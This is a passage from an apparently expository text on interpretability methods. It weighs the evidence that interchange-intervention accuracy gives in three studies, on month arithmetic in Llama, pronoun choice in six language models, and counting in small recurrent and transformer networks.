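When a network fails on a new input format, it may not be running the program on those inputs, or it may be running the program on the wrong numbers. Suppose a network reads "5,50" as 550 and therefore answers no when asked whether the price is between 3 and 8. The program would also answer no if given 550. If the same misreading explains the network's other answers, they support the claim that it runs the program, and the failure is evidence only that it misreads the input.

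Swapping internal values between prompt formats can help locate the fault. The researcher pairs a failed prompt with one that has the same numbers in a familiar format, then copies values from the familiar run into the failed one.

- If copying the price and bounds at an early site repairs the comparisons and the answer, the network probably misread the input.
- If the numbers are right but a comparison is still wrong, the comparison step has failed, which counts against the program on these inputs.
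- If both comparisons are right but the answer is wrong, either the final step has failed or the network uses another site for this format.

Each swap has to be limited to the relevant subspace, because copying the whole activation at a late site could also copy the finished answer. A probe trained on the familiar format can give a first indication of which numbers the network has encoded, but it may fail on the new format.

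A network's failures are the clearest evidence against a program when they depend on something the program ignores. Wu and colleagues kept the bounds between 2.50 and 7.50 apart because Alpaca made errors outside that range. The number-comparison program never uses the distance between the bounds. If Alpaca ran this program and its comparisons were unreliable only within 0.20 of a bound, about 8% of evenly spread prices would be at risk, whether the bounds were 2 or 8 apart. An error rate that changed sharply with the distance would need another explanation. Alpaca might estimate the width of the interval. Or it might favour one answer, in which case its error rate would change with the width because "yes" is correct more often for wide intervals and "no" for narrow ones. Testing the excluded prompts could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

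## Judging three published claims

Readers usually have to judge a published IIA without some of these checks. The three studies below all use DAS, but they differ in task, network size and how much evidence they include beyond the score.

### Months, weekdays and base-10 addition

The first claim concerns how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) claims that Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February by taking the remainder after division by 12. It claims that Llama does the same for weekdays, dividing by 7, and for hours, dividing by 24. The rival program is direct modular addition, which goes from August to February without forming 14. This rival is plausible because small networks can learn to add this way (the Clock is an example) and language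 models arrange months and weekdays in circles.

Feucht and colleagues fitted rotations at the last token of the prompt for the start (a month, day or hour), the offset and the answer. They trained each rotation on 3,584 pairs and tested it on 512, all from prompts that Llama answered correctly. These are the best test scores in layer 18. The start and offset scores come from just before the layer's MLP, and the answer scores from just after it.

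| Task | Start | Offset | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The study doesn't report the accuracy that an intervention with no effect would get, but it must be low for the cyclic tasks. Swapping the starting month at an irrelevant site would leave the network's output unchanged, so the output would match the program's prediction only when the base and source inputs start in the same month, which happens about one time in twelve.

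These scores are high, but they can't help anyone choose between the two programs, because both predict the same month after every one of these swaps. Both programs have a start, an offset and an answer, and they differ only in how they treat the 14.

To look for the 14, Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces for months and for plain addition, then copied the activations in the combined subspace from a months question into a prompt of the form "a + b =". If the subspace holds the unreduced sum, copying from "six months after August" should make Llama answer 14. Llama would have no reason to give that answer if the subspace held only February. In more than 60% of cases, Llama gave either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 (114 instead of 14, for example). It never answered with a month. Questions whose answer is September led to different numbers depending on whether the unreduced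 sum was 9 or 21.

Copying in the other direction also worked. Copying the contents of "6 + 8 =" into a months question made Llama answer February. Across the three cyclic tasks, such swaps in layer 18 gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, they did so about as often as Llama normally gets comparable questions right.

These results are much better evidence than the IIA scores, because nobody fitted a map to make the network answer 14 to a question about months. A map that had memorized answers, or joined two unrelated directions, would not be expected to succeed.

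Llama could still compute the sum but reach its answer by another route. To test this, Feucht and colleagues chose the 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP that write most strongly to the answer subspace for addition, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. They set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero.

| Task | Nothing removed | 28 neurons removed | All others removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
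| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Removing the other 99.8% of neurons is a harsher control than removing 28 random ones, and it did far less damage than removing the 28 identified neurons. Accuracy without those 28 stays well above chance, so something else contributes or compensates, but the study doesn't establish what.

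Feucht and colleagues call the method "base-10" because each of these neurons responds to the sum in a cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, whatever the task, whereas direct modular addition of months would call for a cycle of 12. When they removed only the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Probes trained on plain addition found the same cycles in the other tasks. Steering along the probes' directions changed the answers as predicted on average, but only after they scaled the signal up tenfold, and it largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

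Llama's mistakes are further evidence against a rotation around a circle, which should work equally well past December. Llama answered every months question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those with a larger sum. When it got a question wrong, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. Copying activations from these questions, such as twenty months after October, into an addition prompt still produced the right sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions.

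A further argument is weaker because it relies on probes of only the five main directions of variation. These probes detected no circle of months or weekdays at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer becomes controllable, but an earlier circle could lie outside those directions.

The program for weekdays isn't settled, because the experiments used two incompatible numberings. Copying from weekdays into addition gave sums that were consistently 4 too high, as though Monday were 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues adopted that numbering for the reverse test. For steering, however, they got the most consistent results by numbering Saturday 0, which makes Monday 2. They describe this as messy. Choosing one shift after the fact is a small concession when it corrects a whole table of sums, but the steering results fit a different shift best.

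Feucht and colleagues report no random-network baseline, no control task and no measure of divergence. They repeated the neuron ablations on reworded questions and got similar results where Llama could still do the task. On one rewording about a pregnancy, Llama's accuracy was only 18.75% before any neurons were ablated.

The evidence supports the claim that, for months and hours in these question formats, Llama forms the unreduced sum by layer 18, and that its answers depend heavily on the neurons that help compute it. For weekdays, the dependence on those neurons is just as clear, but it is less clear which numbers stand for the days. How later layers turn a sum such as 14 into February remains unexplained. These results don't conflict with the finding that Llama barely depends on the plane fitted to the carry, because this program has no carry variable.

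### Three ways to choose a pronoun

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, state that high IIA means a hypothesis "is faithfully implemented". Their prompts introduce a technician as "they", for example, then mention a customer as "she", and ask which pronoun completes "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." They test three programs:

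- *Group binding* retrieves the pronoun given for the technician, and answers "they".
- *Recency* repeats the latest pronoun, and answers "she".
- *Stereotype* uses the pronoun that the model associates with technicians when it has no context, and answers "he".

They fitted maps in six language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using the Alpaca study's version of DAS, which also learns the size of the subspace. The site was the token where the model answers, in whichever tested layer scored highest. The output was the most likely of the three pronouns. The best scores ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 for group binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency and 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype.

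They then trained maps on three sets of 14,400 pairs, each meant to isolate one program by making the other two agree on the source. Scores now ranged from 0.25 to 1.00. Qwen2.5-7B had some of the highest scores, and those are the hardest to accept as evidence that the model runs a given program.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Set isolating stereotype | Set isolating recency | Set isolating group binding |
|---|---|---|---|
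| Group binding | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Recency | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Stereotype | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Without context, Qwen associates all 60 occupations in the data with "he". The stereotype variable therefore has only one value, so an intervention that always produced "he" would score 1.00. OLMo-2-1B has the same problem, though its stereotype scores were much lower.

Group binding always predicts the correct pronoun, so Qwen's accuracy is a rough ceiling on group binding's score. For "he", "she" and "they" as subjects, Qwen was correct 49.4% of the time with one person in the prompt and 40.4% with two. After a swap, it gave the predicted pronoun about twice as often as it normally gives the correct one. Much of the effect may well come from the map.

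The do-nothing floor could also be high, but the study doesn't report it. There are only three pronouns available, so the one a swap should produce is often already likely given the unaltered prompt. In one of the study's examples, the source's pronoun is "she", which is also the latest pronoun in the base, so a model that just repeats the latest pronoun would pass without any intervention.

In Gemma-2-9B, training seems to have affected the scores. On the set built so that group binding and recency make the same predictions, the map for group binding scored 0.60 and the map for recency scored 1.00, in the same layer. The gap must therefore come from the training or from some difference in the set-up that Trinley and colleagues don't describe.

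Trinley and colleagues do report three analyses besides IIA. In one, they freeze the map fitted for each program and score it on all three sets. The recency map scored highest on the set that isolates recency in all six models, but the group-binding map didn't score highest on its own set in any of them. The researchers infer that group binding and stereotype behave as "one overlapping subspace", yet still conclude that there are three separable subspaces. They also take the programs' different best layers as a first sign that the programs are separate, but for OLMo-2-7B the layers in their text and table don't match.

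Another analysis combines the programs. If $g$, $r$ and $s$ are the pronouns predicted by group binding, recency and stereotype, the combined model gives each pronoun $a$ the score

$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a = g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a = r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a = s\}$$

Trinley and colleagues fitted the weights to the pronoun probabilities that ten language models gave after the entire state at a layer was swapped. The similarity between predicted and actual probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, which they describe as explaining 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour.

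That figure is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, not the share of predictions that were correct. When a model is unsure, even an uninformed guess can score high. If a model gave the three pronouns 60%, 20% and 20%, a guess of one third each would score about 0.95. The study doesn't report how well such a guess would score on its data.

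The combined model also doesn't use the fitted maps, so it can't confirm that they capture anything real. If anything, it counts against reading IIA as faithful implementation. Group binding had an IIA of 1.00 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.94 in OLMo-2-7B, but dropping it from the combined model only lowered the similarity from 0.958 to 0.957 in Gemma and left it at 0.961 in OLMo. Perhaps the other two programs can compensate for its absence, but then the combined model can't show that the language model relies on group binding.

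The best evidence comes from removing attention heads. Trinley and colleagues ranked heads by how much they helped the model reuse the right pronoun, then removed the top ones. In OLMo-2-1B, removing the top 11 heads lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In four other models, removing the top heads had a smaller effect, but still clearly a larger one than removing random heads. Llama-3.1-8B showed no difference between the two. In Qwen, removing a single head that pushed the model toward the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Each result is based on only 50 examples, but changes as large as those in OLMo and Qwen are unlikely to be noise.

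These ablations show that particular heads matter when no activations are swapped. The heads were selected in a separate experiment, so the ablations don't show that they write to the fitted subspaces. Nobody measured stereotyped answers after removing the heads, so the proposal that stereotype and group binding share them is still a conjecture.

The strongest claim the evidence supports is that a fitted map can often change which pronoun these six models choose. Recency also appears to have its own subspace in these models, and in five of them a limited set of heads helps the model reuse the right pronoun. It is still unknown whether group binding and stereotype are separate mechanisms, or whether the models use any of the fitted subspaces in ordinary runs.

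### Networks that learn to count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied much smaller networks. (This is a different paper from the one on divergence.) Each network reads 1 to 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token, and must then produce one response token for each demonstration token before it stops. All the networks analyzed performed this task with more than 99% accuracy.

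After three demonstrations, the trigger and one response, the main candidate programs would be in these states:

- *Up-Down* keeps one count, which rises during the demonstrations and falls during the responses. It is now 2.
- *Up-Up* keeps two counts, now 3 and 1, and stops when they are equal.
- *Context-distributed* keeps no count. At every step it goes back over the whole sequence and adds 1 for each demonstration and −1 for each response.

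Up-Down and Up-Up also track whether the responses have begun. A swap counts as a success only if the network then gets every remaining response and the stop token right.

Grant and colleagues began with two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which pass a single state from each token to the next. They trained each map on 10,000 pairs and tested it on new ones. In the "varied" task, the demonstrations use three different tokens and the responses use a fourth. In the "shared" task, one token is used for everything except the trigger and the start and stop markers.

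| Network and map | Up-Down count, varied | Up-Up demonstration count, varied | Up-Down count, shared | Up-Up demonstration count, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GRU, general linear map | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LSTM, rotation | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, general linear map | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the varied task, rotations fit Up-Down clearly better than the other program, but general linear maps, which can stretch and skew the activation space, fit both almost equally well. Grant and colleagues note that the single count in one program is the difference between the two counts in the other, and that a map with non-perpendicular subspaces can define one variable in terms of the others. They therefore treat the linear scores as weak evidence about which program a network runs.

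The linear scores also imply that the state holds more than Up-Down needs. Suppose the source has seen three demonstrations and one response, and the base has seen five demonstrations and two responses. Copying the source's demonstration count into the base should leave the base with 3 − 2 = 1 response to go. If the source stored only its remaining count, 2, it would have no record of the 3. So the networks keep some other trace of what they have seen. A linear map may be creating a parasite feature by joining that trace to the direction that controls when the network stops, but the study doesn't test for this directly.

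As a negative control, Grant and colleagues tried a fourth program that moves along a fixed interval in steps whose size depends on the number of demonstrations. With a general linear map, this program reached only 72.2% in a GRU trained on the varied task, so linear maps evidently can't fit everything. But it reached 89.4% in a GRU trained on the shared task, which is uncomfortably close to some of the scores in the table.

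The control program was based on how that GRU's state moves. In the varied task, a GRU's state moves along a line during the demonstrations, jumps sideways at the trigger, and returns along a parallel line, much as expected from Up-Down. In the shared task, it jumps back to the start and moves in the same direction again, at a speed that depends on the number of demonstrations. With a rotation, the control program still scored only 58.1% in the shared task. Grant and colleagues therefore decline to say that these GRUs have a separate count, although a linear map can be used to control them through one with 99% accuracy.

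They also broke down the averages and found that, in GRUs trained on the varied task, swaps failed more often when the two counts were large or far apart, so the variable behaves less like an exact integer than the program's does. IIA was near zero early in training and rose with task accuracy. This is a partial baseline for the rotations, but not for the more flexible linear maps. In one small LSTM, two neurons tracked the count closely, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 0.40.

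The transformers work differently. With a rotation, the Up-Down count scored only 0.11 to 0.13 in two-layer networks. Grant and colleagues then replaced the entire state after the first layer at one response token with the state from another sequence. In the transformers that encode token positions, 96.4% of sequences continued as they would have without the replacement, so the networks weren't passing a running count through that state.

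Their proof explains why. Within a layer, a token can receive only information that other tokens held in the previous layer. If each count is computed from the previous one, each further step needs another attention layer, so two layers can't count to 20 this way. The proof rules out a running count, but it doesn't rule out summing over all the tokens at once, as the context-distributed program does.

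Swapping the value that each token contributes to that sum gave an IIA of 0.88 in transformers without position information and 0.80 in those with it. Transformers with position information can use a shortcut, because the trigger's position reveals how many demonstrations came before it. To block this shortcut, Grant and colleagues trained new transformers on sequences with meaningless filler tokens mixed in, and IIA rose to 0.935. (The text gives this figure for the filler task, but the appendix table lists it under the shared task.) They conclude that the original networks relied partly on position. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it compares networks with different training. Adding filler tokens to the original networks' input would have tested them more directly.

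They also worked out how a one-layer transformer with no position information could do a simplified version of the task. Each token would add a fixed contribution to the attention sum, so adding or subtracting a contribution by hand should move the stopping point. Doing this moved the stopping point as predicted, with 100% accuracy. The test used no fitted map, so the effect could not have come from one.

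For GRUs and LSTMs trained on the varied task, the evidence supports the claim that they keep one count that goes up and then down, at least for numbers up to 20. A recurrent network carries information forward only through its state, which removes one common doubt about whether the intervention site matters, but no ablation confirms that the network needs the fitted subspace. For GRUs trained on the shared task, the evidence supports only a control claim. The two-layer transformers keep no running count, and the ones with position information probably combine summing with reading positions.

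### The checks side by side

In this table, "partly done" means the researchers ran a related test or covered only some of the networks. "Not reported" doesn't count as a failure, because the claim might pass the check if someone ran it.

| Check | Base-10 addition | Pronouns | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and site stated | Done | Partly done | Done |
| Do-nothing floor or output-changing pairs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
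| Rival programs separated | Done | Partly done | Done |
| Map limited to rotations | Done | Done | Done, and compared with linear maps |
| Random-network baseline or control task | Not reported | Not reported | Partly done |
| Map tested beyond its training data | Done | Partly done | Partly done |
| Parasite features excluded | Partly done | Not reported | Partly done |
| Divergence measured | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
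| Ablation | Partly done (neurons) | Partly done (heads) | Not reported |
| Search for missing parts | Partly done | Partly done | Not reported |
| Probes | Done | Not reported | Not reported |
| Behaviour on new inputs or pattern of errors | Done | Partly done | Partly done |
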